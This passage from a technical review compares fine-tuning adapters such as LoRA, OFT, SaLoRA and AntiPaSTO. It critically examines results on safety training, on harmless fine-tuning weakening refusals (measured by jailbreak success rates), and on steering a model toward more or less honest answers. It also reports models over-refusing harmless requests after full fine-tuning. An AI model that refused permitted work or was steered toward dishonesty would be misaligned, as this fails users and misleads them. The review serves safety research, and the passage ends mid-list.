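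The KL account also implies a minimum KL divergence for a given behavioral edit. Suppose a model drops its correct answer 40% of the time when a user objects, and we want to reduce this to 5%. Any edit that achieves this on every such prompt has a KL divergence of at least 0.4 log(0.4/0.05) + 0.6 log(0.6/0.95), or about 0.56, whether it rotates the weights or adds to them. A rotation could still help by avoiding unnecessary shifts, such as changes in the wording or length of answers, or by making a shift of the same size do less harm to the model's other abilities.

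## Safety training with additive updates confined to chosen directions

Researchers can also limit unwanted changes by choosing in advance which directions an update must avoid. A projection-constrained update adds a matrix to the weights, as LoRA does, and keeps that matrix perpendicular to those directions. Papers on this approach often call their methods "orthogonal", but in a different sense from OFT. OFT rotates the weights, which preserves every angle between neurons, whereas a projection-constrained update can change those angles.

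This second meaning matters here because most of the research on fine-tuning and safety uses additive updates, with or without such a constraint.

### Protecting the strongest singular directions

Xiong and Xie (2026), in *OPLoRA*, assume that a model's essential knowledge lies in the directions with the largest singular values. Let the columns of Uₖ be a layer's k strongest input directions and the columns of Vₖ the matching output directions. OPLoRA trains B and A as LoRA does, but places a fixed projection on each side:

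W = W₀ + P(BA)Q, with P = I − UₖUₖᵀ and Q = I − VₖVₖᵀ.

P removes whatever part of the update lies along the protected input directions, and Q does the same for the output directions.

The update leaves the k protected pairs of singular vectors and their singular values unchanged, whatever B and A are. For a protected pair uᵢ and vᵢ with singular value σᵢ, the SVD gives W₀vᵢ = σᵢuᵢ and uᵢᵀW₀ = σᵢvᵢᵀ. Because vᵢ is a column of Vₖ, Qvᵢ = vᵢ − vᵢ = 0, so the update adds nothing and Wvᵢ is still σᵢuᵢ. Similarly, uᵢᵀP = 0, so uᵢᵀW is still σᵢvᵢᵀ. Since both equations hold for W, uᵢ, σᵢ and vᵢ are still part of an SVD. This requires both projections. With only P, for example, Wvᵢ would equal σᵢuᵢ + PBAvᵢ, which usually points in a different direction from uᵢ.

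In the layer with w₁ = (1, 0) and w₂ = (0.6, 0.8), the strongest input direction is (0.894, 0.447), with a singular value of 1.265. Suppose we protect it and then try to add (0, 0.5) to w₁. After both projections, the update adds (−0.1, 0.2) to w₁ and (0.1, −0.2) to w₂, giving (0.9, 0.2) and (0.7, 0.6). The update leaves the larger singular value and its directions unchanged, but it halves the smaller one from 0.632 to 0.316 and reduces the angle between the neurons from 53.1° to 28.1°.

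OFT keeps all the singular values but can rotate any input direction, including the strongest, whereas OPLoRA keeps k directions fixed and leaves the rest free. OPLoRA doesn't limit the size of the update, so it could still add a strong new direction of the kind that Shuttleworth and colleagues linked to forgetting.

The table compares LoRA with OPLoRA at k = 128. "Retained" is the average accuracy on three tests of other subjects. "Target" is the average score on eight tests for commonsense, the GSM8K score for mathematics, or the MBPP score for programming.

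| Model and training subject | LoRA: retained | OPLoRA: retained | LoRA: target | OPLoRA: target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B, commonsense | 30.8 | 31.3 | 66.9 | 67.7 |
| LLaMA-2-7B, mathematics | 49.6 | 51.7 | 44.9 | 49.4 |
| LLaMA-2-7B, programming | 56.1 | 56.5 | 37.6 | 39.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, commonsense | 49.5 | 49.9 | 68.4 | 68.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 61.0 | 61.8 | 82.2 | 83.7 |
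| Qwen2.5-7B, programming | 60.3 | 60.7 | 80.2 | 80.4 |

OPLoRA is ahead in every comparison, but mostly by less than a point. The one larger gain in retention, on LLaMA-2 after mathematics training, comes mainly from the easier half of ARC, where accuracy was 67.3% instead of 62.2%. Xiong and Xie don't report scores from before training, so we can't tell how much forgetting there was to prevent. They also gave every method the same learning rate. After commonsense training on LLaMA-2, OPLoRA with k = 16 has exactly the same scores as LoRA on all three retention tests, which looks like a copying error.

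These gains are modest. KeepLoRA, which also avoids the strongest directions, retained a lot in PEFT-Arena but learned less. Strong directions may not matter most for a given behavior. For safety training, researchers usually choose the directions from data.

### When safety training costs general ability

Safety training teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, but it can make the model worse at other things, a loss researchers call the "alignment tax". *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (2025) discusses the same problem in reasoning models, where it is called the "safety tax".

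In *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace*, Mou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested whether LoRA reduces the tax. They trained three chat models on 4,000 harmful requests paired with safe replies. In one version of full fine-tuning, they also mixed in 12,000 ordinary examples to protect general ability. The table shows how often jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safeguards) succeeded on the WildJailbreak test, along with three measures of ability. MT-Bench is scored out of 10.

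| | Jailbreaks, % (lower is better) | MT-Bench | MMLU, % | MATH-500, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, before | 40.05 | 7.65 | 70.43 | 71.2 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.05 | 6.64 | 67.22 | 60.4 |
| Full, with ordinary data | 16.25 | 6.80 | 68.84 | 61.4 |
| LoRA | 7.80 | 7.64 | 69.47 | 70.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, before | 18.30 | 7.43 | 54.48 | 45.8 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.05 | 6.06 | 9.34 | 32.6 |
| Full, with ordinary data | 15.30 | 7.10 | 63.41 | 42.0 |
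| LoRA | 0.45 | 7.31 | 53.49 | 45.6 |
| Mistral-7B, before | 56.70 | 6.55 | 56.81 | 10.0 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.00 | 3.08 | 6.25 | 0.4 |
| Full, with ordinary data | 29.35 | 5.83 | 55.50 | 14.4 |
| LoRA | 7.15 | 6.20 | 53.36 | 12.6 |

LoRA removed most of the jailbreaks with little harm to the models' other abilities, without any ordinary data. On Qwen, it did better on all four measures than full fine-tuning that included ordinary data. The collapsed MMLU scores under full fine-tuning, 6 and 9%, don't show a loss of knowledge, since guessing would score about 25%. Mou and colleagues read the answers and found that the models often refused harmless requests, which is still a serious fault.

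With DPO on the same harmful requests, LoRA again preserved more ability, but it left the models less safe than full fine-tuning did. On Qwen, 29.4% of jailbreaks still succeeded after LoRA training, compared with 16.0% after full fine-tuning. On Mistral, the figures were 40.0% and 0.05%. LoRA probably preserved more ability here at least partly because it changed the model less.

Mou and colleagues' geometric explanation is that LoRA makes safety changes in a small set of directions largely orthogonal to those the model already uses. They report that safety updates overlapped less with the original directions than updates from training on programming or finance, and did less harm. But LoRA doesn't enforce this separation, and some of it would occur by chance, because in 4,096 dimensions a random direction has only about 3% of its squared length inside any particular set of 128 dimensions.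 Three training subjects are also too few to show that the overlap causes the harm.

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, do enforce a separation, but between gradients instead of singular directions. Their method, OGPSA, measures how well the model handles general data with a loss L and computes its gradient g. For a small change Δθ to the weights θ,

L(θ + Δθ) ≈ L(θ) + gᵀΔθ.

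If the change is perpendicular to g, the loss on general data stays the same to a first approximation. OGPSA therefore removes the part of each safety gradient s that lies along the general gradients:

s′ = s − G(Gᵀs),

where the columns of G are perpendicular vectors of length 1 that span the general gradients. In the main experiments G has only two columns, one from data on helpfulness and one from data on truthfulness, with 200 examples each. The method recomputes them every few steps, because the gradients change as the weights move.

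The next table gives results after supervised training on 10,000 safety examples. StrongReject and WildChat measure safety, and higher is better in every column.

| | StrongReject | WildChat | MMLU, % | IFEval, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, before | 56.6 | 15.8 | 71.1 | 67.3 |
| Ordinary safety training | 97.3 | 50.0 | 70.0 | 57.1 |
| LoRA | 96.6 | 42.6 | 69.1 | 51.2 |
| OGPSA | 94.8 | 47.0 | 70.9 | 60.3 |
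| Qwen2.5-7B, before | 44.8 | 16.0 | 73.5 | 64.3 |
| Ordinary safety training | 90.5 | 64.2 | 72.0 | 57.3 |
| LoRA | 95.5 | 68.8 | 71.5 | 51.4 |
| OGPSA | 87.4 | 57.6 | 73.2 | 63.0 |

On Qwen, OGPSA kept most of the instruction-following ability that ordinary training lost, and on Llama it kept about a third. Its safety scores were a few points lower. With DPO on Qwen, however, OGPSA scored 72.6 on StrongReject, compared with 63.6 for ordinary DPO, so the method doesn't work merely by weakening the safety training.

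The paper's headline figure exaggerates the benefit. Sun and colleagues report that after supervised training followed by DPO, OGPSA raised the average gain from 19.74% to 32.98% on Llama and from 33.98% to 42.74% on Qwen. This average uses relative changes, so it gives great weight to SimpleQA, a test of hard factual questions on which the models score close to zero. SimpleQA accounts for more than the whole improvement on Llama, where its score rose from 0.28% to 3.28%, and for most of the improvement on Qwen. The IFEval scores are better evidence. They rose from 43.3% to 57.7% on Llama and from 51.9% to 64.0% on Qwen.

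The data used to compute G also affects what OGPSA protects. When Sun and colleagues used only the helpfulness gradient with DPO, Qwen scored 1.94% on SimpleQA, close to the 1.57% from ordinary DPO. With the truthfulness gradient, it scored 3.17%. The researchers say that the guarantee is local and covers only the chosen losses.

LoRA can add safety with little loss of other abilities, but their results also show that it doesn't do so reliably. LoRA reduced instruction following more than ordinary training did on both models, and after the additional DPO stage its IFEval score fell to 16.8% on Llama and 29.4% on Qwen. The two teams' conclusions differ partly because Mou and colleagues didn't test IFEval. After supervised training alone, both teams found that LoRA lowered MMLU by only one or two points on Qwen and Llama. Their training data and settings also differed.

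### When harmless fine-tuning weakens safety

A model that already refuses harmful requests may refuse fewer of them after further training on harmless data, even though nobody wanted this change.

Li, Si and colleagues (2025) measured the effect on four chat models in *SaLoRA*. They trained each model on Alpaca, a general set of instructions and answers, then gave it harmful requests and used a separate model to judge the replies. The table shows the percentage of harmful replies with adapters of rank 16 and 32.

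| | Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-13B | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.4 | 47.8 |
| LoRA | 23.7 and 31.7 | 15.7 and 13.8 | 11.7 and 8.7 | 82.5 and 71.7 |
| DoRA | 23.7 and 25.3 | 18.8 and 16.7 | 10.1 and 9.4 | 64.5 and 66.7 |
| PiSSA | 31.7 and 35.7 | 17.4 and 18.1 | 13.8 and 14.5 | 83.3 and 86.9 |
| SaLoRA | 3.5 and 4.4 | 2.9 and 3.5 | 2.9 and 1.4 | 31.7 and 36.5 |

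LoRA, DoRA and PiSSA all made every model less safe. DoRA trains the length of each neuron's weight vector separately from its direction, but this made no consistent difference, except on Mistral, which was already unsafe before training.

SaLoRA, the researchers' own method, prevented most of the damage. It first runs the original model on about 300 harmful prompts with safe replies and records each layer's outputs. The SVD of these outputs gives their 32 strongest directions, which form the columns of a matrix S. SaLoRA then applies the projection I − SSᵀ to everything the adapter adds to the layer's output, so the adapter can still change the layer's response to a harmful prompt, but not along those 32 directions. *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation* (2025) more strictly keeps adapter updates in the null space of harmful inputs, so the adapter adds nothing to the layer's output for those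 inputs.

The constraint didn't seem to stop the models from learning. After training on commonsense questions at rank 16, Llama-2-7B averaged 62.9% with SaLoRA and 59.2% with LoRA. It gave harmful replies to 0.0% of the requests with SaLoRA and 7.8% with LoRA. But SaLoRA also starts its adapters from values computed on the new task's data, and without those starting values it learned less well than LoRA.

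Li and colleagues also trained a simple classifier to recognize harmful prompts from the original model's internal activity. Its accuracy dropped by more than ten points in each layer after LoRA training but hardly changed after SaLoRA training. This fits their explanation that LoRA disturbs the signals that trigger a refusal. The safety test somewhat favors SaLoRA because the test prompts and the prompts that define the protected directions both come from AdvBench.

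Fine-tuning on harmless data doesn't always reduce safety this much. In *Efficiency vs. Alignment*, Taraghi, Pequignot and colleagues (2025) analyzed 235 models that they had fine-tuned from four chat models on harmless conversations. The share of safe replies fell by 2.58 points on average, which was not statistically significant. The fine-tuning method and the starting model mattered more than the learning rate or the number of passes through the data. LoRA and IA³ tended to keep models safe, while two methods that train extra prompt vectors tended to make them less safe. Gemma was the only starting model with a significant average decline.

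IA³ learns vectors that scale some of the model's internal signals instead of adding to them. It had the most stable safety scores of the four methods, but it trains very few parameters, so its stability may only mean that it changed the models very little. Scaling also isn't rotation, and the study didn't include OFT or any other rotation-based method.

The average may also understate the risk a little, because Taraghi and colleagues removed 29 models that failed to run or had lost most of their conversational ability. When they trained another 96 models on programming examples, safety did fall significantly.

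A projection can only help if the directions it protects are the ones safety depends on, and two papers give reasons to doubt that they are. *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025) argues that safety has no directions of its own. If that is right, protecting safety also blocks some useful learning. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) examines whether harmless training damages safety because its gradients conflict with those for safety. Under full fine-tuning, examples with less conflict did less damage, but attacks still succeeded more than 52% of the time even after training on the sets with the least conflict.

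### A change of coordinates that doesn't rotate the weights

If safety is spread across many weights, one could first look for coordinates where it is more concentrated. *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization* (Kim, Won and colleagues, 2026) does this with an orthogonal matrix, so its method, WSR-Tune, is easy to mistake for a form of OFT.

WSR-Tune records the inputs to each layer while the model processes harmful prompts and safe refusals. From these it computes a complete set of perpendicular input directions, the columns of an orthogonal matrix U, and rewrites every neuron in those coordinates. It then freezes the 10% of the coefficients to which the safety loss is most sensitive and trains the rest. In the convention where neurons are columns, the new weights are

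W = W₀ + U(D ∘ M),

where D is the learned change, M is 0 for frozen coefficients and 1 for the others, and ∘ multiplies matching entries. U stays fixed throughout. If D is zero, the weights are exactly the pretrained ones, so the model never uses rotated weights. WSR-Tune is an additive method that uses a rotation to decide what to freeze.

Confining additive updates to chosen directions doesn't preserve angles either. Suppose the new directions for the two-neuron layer are (0.8, 0.6) and (−0.6, 0.8). Along these directions, w₁ = (1, 0) has coefficients 0.8 and −0.6. If we freeze the first coefficient and training changes the second to 0, w₁ becomes (0.64, 0.48). Freezing the first coefficient keeps the neuron's output for the input (0.8, 0.6) at 0.8. But the length of w₁ falls from 1 to 0.8, and its angle to w₂ falls from 53.1° to 16.3°.

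Kim and colleagues compare WSR-Tune with full fine-tuning and eight other ways of protecting safety. They also compare a LoRA version with plain LoRA, SaLoRA and another projection method, SafeLoRA. They test no rotation methods and mention PSOFT only when discussing related work. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded, averaged over direct requests and three kinds of jailbreak. The Llama-3.1 model was trained on MATH and the others on GSM8K.

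| | Full fine-tuning | WSR-Tune | LoRA | WSR-Tune with LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 20.78 | 6.90 | 25.86 | 7.42 |
| Llama-2-13B | 10.04 | 1.35 | 21.59 | 3.00 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.28 | 5.62 | 5.82 | 4.18 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3.62 | 2.68 | 3.11 | 3.00 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 5.37 | 4.99 | 12.92 | 5.20 |

The method works best where harmless training did the most damage, and it usually reduces accuracy only slightly. On Llama-2-7B, accuracy on GSM8K was 39.0% with WSR-Tune and 41.2% with full fine-tuning. With LoRA, the drop was 2.7 points on that model and 3.8 points on the 13-billion-parameter model.

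However, the change of coordinates seems to contribute less than the freezing. When Kim and colleagues froze the most safety-sensitive weights in the original coordinates, the attack rate on Llama-2-7B fell from 20.78% to 9.17%. Switching to the new coordinates lowered it by another 2.3 points, to 6.90%, but reduced accuracy by 1.4 points. Some of that gap could be random variation, because mixing the output coordinates at random, which adds no information about safety, changed the attack rate by 1.3 points. Freezing 1% of the coefficients worked as well as freezing 10%, and freezing 30% worked slightly worse.

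The optimizer may also affect the results. The researchers trained with AdamW, which adjusts the step size for each coefficient separately, so a change of coordinates alters training even if nothing is frozen. A run in the new coordinates without freezing would show how much this matters, but the ablation doesn't include one.

Kim and colleagues also retested SaLoRA and got much less favorable results. In 9 of 11 combinations of model and training data, attacks succeeded more often after SaLoRA training than after plain LoRA training. On Llama-2-7B, the success rates were 30.75% with SaLoRA and 25.86% with LoRA. One likely reason for the worse results is that most of the successful attacks were jailbreaks, while Li and colleagues mainly tested direct requests, which almost never succeeded in the new study. Kim and colleagues also used different training data and a higher learning rate, and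 they may not have found SaLoRA's best settings. Still, protection that depends this much on the test is a safety problem because attackers choose the prompts.

### Whether rotation would protect safety better

None of these studies compares a rotation with a well-tuned LoRA on safety, and nobody else appears to have published such a comparison. In the closest experiments with rotation, RoPO's tests covered answer quality and commonsense, and PEFT-Arena had no safety tests. Rotation might be better than LoRA at keeping safety training from reducing general ability, or at keeping harmless training from weakening refusals, but these experiments give no direct evidence for either.

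There is some reason to try OFT for safety training, because its most consistent advantage in PEFT-Arena was in following instructions, which is also what LoRA lost most clearly in Sun and colleagues' safety training. But the methods that protected safety used data to decide what to protect, whereas OFT preserves the same angles whatever the model's training was about. A layer's response to a harmful prompt can also change even if every angle stays fixed.

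The two meanings of "orthogonal" are compatible, though, and combining them would test the value of preserving angles much more cleanly than comparing OFT with LoRA directly. HRA, the method built from reflections, leaves a layer's output unchanged for any input perpendicular to all of its reflection vectors. Keeping those vectors perpendicular to the inputs that harmful prompts produce would therefore preserve the layer's response to those inputs, while the reflections preserve every angle between neurons. An additive update BA can preserve the same responses if the columns of B are perpendicular to the same inputs, but it can change the angles. The test would compare how often new jailbreaks succeed after each kind of update, with the learning rate tuned for each method and accuracy on the new task held equal.

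## Honesty steering with rotated singular vectors

*AntiPaSTO* (Clark, 2026) compares a rotation-based adapter with LoRA on a behavioral edit and tests the edit on situations unlike its training data. The adapter makes a language model more or less honest, depending on the sign of a coefficient. Clark trained it on 800 pairs of prompts that differ only in the words "honest" and "dishonest", then tested it on 1,360 moral dilemmas. The method changed many of a small model's answers, but it stopped working when Clark replaced the rotation-based adapter with LoRA. LoRA may have failed to learn the edit at all, so this result doesn't establish that rotated edits generalize better.

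### An edit that runs in both directions

AntiPaSTO changes the matrices that write to the model's running internal state, one in each attention block and one in each feed-forward block. In each matrix it edits 128 singular directions and freezes the rest. In the convention used here, where the columns of U are input directions, the new weights are

W(α) = U R(α) (Σ + αD) Vᵀ + W_rest.

U, Σ and V contain only the 128 chosen components, and W_rest is the frozen remainder. R(α) is a 128 by 128 orthogonal matrix that rotates the chosen input directions among themselves. D is a diagonal matrix of learned changes to the singular values. Setting α to 0 gives the pretrained weights, and setting it to 1 or −1 gives the two opposite edits.

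Clark builds R(α) with the Cayley transform, so R(−α) is exactly the inverse of R(α). In the two-neuron layer, a rotation that takes w₁ = (1, 0) to (0.866, 0.5) at α = 1 takes it to (0.866, −0.5) at α = −1. Subtracting the equivalent additive update from w₁ instead gives (1.134, −0.5), which is 24% longer than w₁ and only 23.8° away from it, rather than 30°. This difference nearly disappears for small rotations.

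If D were zero, the edit would rotate the whole matrix, leaving most input directions fixed and preserving every angle between neurons. A nonzero D changes the singular values, and usually the neurons' lengths and the angles between them. AntiPaSTO is therefore related to OFT but is not a pure rotation. It is also an additive update of rank at most 128, so a rank-128 LoRA adapter could produce exactly the same weights at α = 1.

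To choose the 128 directions, the method multiplies each singular value by how much the layer's inputs vary along the corresponding direction on sample prompts, and keeps the directions with the highest scores. A third of them come from the honest prompts, a third from the dishonest ones and a third from the difference between the two.

### Training on the gap between two prompts

In a typical pair, one prompt tells the model that it is honest, the other tells it that it is dishonest, and both then ask for the capital of France. Clark stops the model before it answers and records its hidden state, the activations at the last token. Clark argues that if the model would answer the two prompts differently, the cause must already be present in the difference between the two hidden states. This method doesn't require anyone to label which answers are better.

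Let d be the difference between the honest and dishonest hidden states in the original model. Let δ₊ and δ₋ be the amounts by which this difference changes at α = 1 and α = −1. Training tries to make the following quantity as negative as possible:

a = cos(δ₊, d) · cos(δ₋, d) · c,

where c, between 0 and 1, is the share of the change that falls within eight relevant directions. The product is negative only if one setting widens the gap between the two prompts and the other narrows or reverses it. The loss doesn't determine which setting means "honest", so Clark finds that out afterwards on a small validation set.

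A change that moves both hidden states equally far toward honesty cancels out of δ₊ and δ₋, so the main loss doesn't directly train the model to answer an ordinary question more honestly. A second term helps connect the edit to behavior by penalizing the adapter unless the two settings shift the model's preference between paired answers in opposite directions.

A third term, the coherence limit, keeps the steered model from producing nonsense. For each token, Clark measures the total variation distance between the original and steered probabilities, which is the share of probability that has moved from some tokens to others. The allowed distance is

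θ = 0.3 √(H + 0.1),

where H is the entropy of the original probabilities, a measure of how uncertain the model was. If the model was certain of the next token, at most 9.5% of the probability can move without a penalty. If it was split evenly between two tokens, 26.7% can move. Beyond the limit, the penalty grows steeply.

The coherence limit acts on the model's outputs, so it would apply equally to a LoRA adapter. Shenfeld and colleagues found that the shift in a model's answers predicts forgetting, and AntiPaSTO restricts a similar shift directly. If a steered model stays coherent, the limit could be the reason, rather than the rotation.

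### What Steering F1 measures

The test dilemmas come from DailyDilemmas, an existing benchmark. In one of them, a project manager notices a colleague using company resources for a personal project and must decide whether to report it. The model answers yes or no, and the benchmark labels which answer is more honest. Clark added control questions that honesty steering shouldn't affect, such as math problems and a choice between blue and red as a favorite color.

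Clark's own measure, Steering F1, depends on how many answers flip between yes and no. It starts by subtracting the honesty answers that flipped the wrong way from those that flipped the intended way. Call the result N, or zero if it is negative. Then

Steering F1 = 100 · m · 2PR / (P + R), where P = N / (N + control answers that flipped) and R = N / number of honesty questions.

The factor m is a penalty based on the model's answer probabilities, and it makes little difference to the main results. Each flip also counts for more if the model was confident in its original answer.

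On Gemma-3-1B, AntiPaSTO scored 31.2, compared with 13.0 for engineered prompts and 4.5 for simple prompts to be honest or dishonest. RepEng, which adds a fixed vector to the model's activations, changed no answers.

| | Steering F1 | Honesty answers flipped as intended, % | Flipped the wrong way, % | Control answers flipped, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AntiPaSTO | 31.2 | 29.9 | 1.9 | 47.0 |
| Simple prompts | 4.5 | 10.0 | 1.3 | 13.4 |
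| RepEng | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The paper's headline claim that AntiPaSTO beats prompting by 6.9 times is based on simple prompts. Against engineered prompts, the ratio is 2.4. Much of the 6.9 ratio comes from weighting answers by confidence. Without the weighting and m, and assuming equal numbers of honesty and control questions, the flip rates in the table give scores of about 32 for AntiPaSTO and 14 for simple prompts. The weighting is reasonable because a confident answer is harder to change, but for a reader who only wants to know how many answers changed, the gap is about two to one.

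The edit also flipped 47% of the control answers, which is a bigger problem. It should have left these answers alone, yet it flipped a larger share of them than of the honesty answers it was meant to change. For each honesty answer it flipped as intended, it flipped slightly more control answers than simple prompting did. Such an edit is hard to describe as doing little damage to the rest of the model, which is what advocates of rotation mainly hope for.

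The control results also raise the possibility that the edit partly changes something other than honesty. In an example run on OLMo-3-7B-Think, moving α from −1 to 1 raised the log-odds of the honest answer by 0.8, of correct mathematics answers by 1.0, and of an arbitrary preference by 1.6. An edit that made the model more likely to say yes to any question could produce this pattern. On Gemma, few honesty answers flipped the wrong way, which a bias toward yes could explain only if yes is usually the honest answer. Scoring dilemmas where honesty favors yes separately from those where it favors no would settle the question.

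### Replacing the rotation with LoRA

Clark removed or replaced parts of the method to see which ones mattered.

| Version | Steering F1 |
|---|---|
| Full method | 21.4 |
| Without singular-value scaling | 10.7 |
| LoRA in place of the SVD adapter | 1.0 |
| Without rotation (two runs) | about 0.2 |

The method as Clark built it clearly needs the rotation. But the version without singular-value scaling, the only one in the table that exactly preserves the angles between neurons, scored half as much as the full method. RoPO also did much worse when limited to rotation. Both results suggest that strict rotation is too restrictive for this kind of edit.

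Removing the rotation also removes nearly all the trainable parameters. With 128 directions, each matrix has 128 × 127/2 = 8,128 parameters for the rotation and 128 for the singular-value scaling. The collapse to 0.2 might therefore have happened only because 128 parameters per matrix are too few.

The LoRA result has a different problem. Clark reports that the LoRA variants either failed to learn or found a degenerate way to lower the loss, so the comparison doesn't show how well a successfully learned LoRA edit generalizes. To show that rotation generalizes better, the rotation and LoRA adapters would have to learn the training task about equally well, and the rotation adapter would then have to do better on the dilemmas.

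Clark tuned LoRA over ranks of 8, 32 and 96, learning rates of 0.0001 and 0.001, and several ways of initializing and constraining the adapter. Many adapter papers tune their baselines less than this. The search was still coarse, because it tried only two learning rates, a factor of ten apart, and no rank as high as the 128 directions that AntiPaSTO adjusts.

Clark also seems to have developed the rest of the training procedure around the rotation. For the first half of training, Clark switches off the term that makes the two settings change the model's preference in opposite directions, because it produces unstable gradients "before the adapter learns meaningful rotations". Without this delay, Steering F1 fell from about 15 to below 1. Changing the training schedule was thus enough to make the rotation adapter fail as badly as LoRA did, so LoRA might need a different schedule or different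 weights for the terms in the loss.

Clark infers from the failures that adapters like LoRA are fundamentally unsuited to this task because they parameterize changes to the weights. That seems too strong, since AntiPaSTO also changes the weights, and a LoRA adapter of sufficient rank could produce the same weights. The failed variants also include DeLoRA, which limits the size of the update, and RoAd, which rotates pairs of activations and learns a separate magnitude. RoAd's failure suggests that rotation is not enough to make an edit work.

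A software fault could also explain the paper's LoRA results. In working notes that wassname published as *PEFT Adapter papers*, Clark describes the LoRA code then in use as scaling the weights in a way that "breaks gradient flow", and an adapter can't learn without a proper gradient. Clark doesn't say whether this code produced the paper's LoRA results, so this is only a reason for caution. Clark also describes VeRA and IA³ as "proven working" for reversible steering, while the paper lists both among the methods that failed. "Proven working" may mean only that the coefficient worked as intended.

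The ablation scores suggest that the rotation matters, but Clark writes that the SVD adapter "may not be load-bearing" compared with simpler alternatives, meaning that the method might work without it.

A better control would remove only the orthogonality from AntiPaSTO, replacing R(α) with I + αM, where M can be any 128 by 128 matrix, and keeping the same directions, loss and schedule. One could tune both versions until they separate the training prompts equally well, then compare them on the dilemmas. If the rotation still did better, that would be evidence that orthogonality helps an edit generalize.

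### Variation between seeds and models

The score on Gemma-3-1B has a standard deviation of 5.3 points across random seeds, and Clark gives 5 to 7 points as typical. The full method also scored almost ten points lower in the ablations than in the main results. Given this variation, the drop from 21.4 to 10.7 when singular-value scaling is removed suggests that scaling helps but does not establish it. The much larger drop with LoRA is unlikely to be due to chance.

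Results also differ widely between models. The table compares AntiPaSTO with simple prompts.

| | AntiPaSTO, F1 | Simple prompts, F1 | Control answers flipped by AntiPaSTO, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-270M | 38.7 | 0.0 | 19.9 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 31.2 | 4.5 | 47.0 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 5.5 | 0.6 | 17.0 |
| Gemma-3-12B, best run | 43.9 | 17.2 | 67.9 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 11.2 | 0.0 | 20.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | 9.3 | 2.6 | 19.2 |
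| Llama-3.1-8B, best run | 9.4 | 19.9 | 50.6 |

At the default settings, the method often fails on models with more than four billion parameters, either breaking down numerically or overfitting. Clark got the 12-billion-parameter result, and a reported best score of 25.7 for Qwen3-14B, by trying other settings. The same settings can succeed with one seed and fail with another. Choosing the best of several runs makes a method look better than it would in normal use, and on Llama even the best run did worse than simple prompts. Clark attributes the failures to limited development time on large models. That may be right, but LoRA might also have worked with more development.

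The preprint tests only honesty. The abstract for *AntiPaSTO* on the website of ICML, a machine learning conference, says that the method also won on five of six tested value axes. This makes it less likely that the honesty result is peculiar to one word pair, but it doesn't separate the effect of rotation from that of the rest of the method.

### Rotation in speech recognition

Clark took the idea of rotating the input directions and fixing the output directions from SSVD, a speech recognition method, and cites it as evidence that such rotations work well on unfamiliar data. Wang, Watanabe and Van hamme (2025), in *SSVD*, reasoned that a child who says "wabbit" changes the sound but not the word, so an adapter should change a layer's input directions and leave its output directions fixed. Like AntiPaSTO, SSVD rotates some of the input directions and shifts their singular values.

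They fine-tuned speech recognizers on recordings of children speaking English and, separately, on Dutch and Flemish. The original training data included neither children's speech nor Flemish. The table shows the percentage of words that a one-billion-parameter model got wrong.

| | Trained parameters, millions | Child speech | Dutch and Flemish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | – | 19.3 | 46.3 |
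| LoRA, rank 32 | 42.3 | 15.1 | 15.1 |
| DoRA, rank 32 | 42.9 | 14.2 | 18.4 |
| PiSSA, rank 32 | 42.3 | 14.3 | 15.3 |
| SSVD, 40% of directions | 31.9 | 13.8 | 15.4 |
| Full fine-tuning | 1,010 | 12.4 | 17.7 |

On child speech, SSVD made fewer errors than the other adapters and used fewer parameters. On Dutch and Flemish, LoRA was slightly ahead, and it led by more on a model a tenth the size (a 19.7% error rate against 20.9%). These are good results for SSVD as an efficient way to learn, but they don't measure out-of-distribution generalization, because the test recordings come from the same collections as the fine-tuning data. The recordings were out of distribution for the original model but not for the fine-tuned one. A test comparable to Clark's would train on one kind of speech that is new to the original model and test on another.

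Wang and colleagues ran the control missing from AntiPaSTO, training both an orthogonal matrix and an unconstrained one of the same size on child speech. The unconstrained matrix gave a lower error rate than the exactly orthogonal one in all 11 combinations of model and number of directions, by 0.1 to 1.6 percentage points. But it has twice as many parameters, and at similar parameter counts the orthogonal version was usually as good or better. As with PSOFT, the constraint saves parameters, but rotating a given set of directions gives no better results than transforming them freely.

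Wang, Watanabe and Van hamme (2026) measured forgetting in a follow-up, *SSVD-O*, which can also adjust some of the output directions. They trained a small model on Dutch and Flemish and tested it on six other languages it had learned earlier. The table shows the change in error rate, in percentage points, so a negative number means learning and a positive one means forgetting.

| | Dutch and Flemish | Average of six other languages |
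|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | −38.6 | +78.1 |
| LoRA, rank 256 | −24.6 | +19.2 |
| DoRA, rank 256 | −27.7 | +38.7 |
| SSVD, all input directions | −30.7 | +27.5 |
| SSVD-O, all input directions | −33.4 | +40.1 |
| SSVD-O, 40% of input directions | −29.7 | +17.7 |

Rotating all the input directions taught the model more than LoRA did but also caused more forgetting. SSVD-O with 40% of the input directions had the best balance, learning more than LoRA and forgetting slightly less. This version also changes output directions, which alters the angles between neurons, so preserving those angles can't explain its low forgetting. Rotating fewer input directions seems to matter more, since the two SSVD-O versions adjust the same number of output directions and differ only in how many input directions they rotate.

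### Reading adapters as hypotheses

In the post *adapters as representational hypotheses*, Clark argues that each adapter embodies a hypothesis about a model's geometry, so comparing adapters can reveal something about the model as well as which adapter to use. LoRA is based on the hypothesis that useful changes have low rank, and OFT on the hypothesis that they preserve the angles between neurons. If a constrained adapter beats a less constrained one at the same budget, the constraint may match real structure in the model. Clark thinks the evidence is stronger if the advantage also appears on unfamiliar data.

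From a survey of about 30 methods, Clark concludes that a model's own singular directions are a better place to start than random ones, that orthogonal adapters "preserve something real", and that it helps to separate the direction of a change from its size. The post also names several reasons for doubt:

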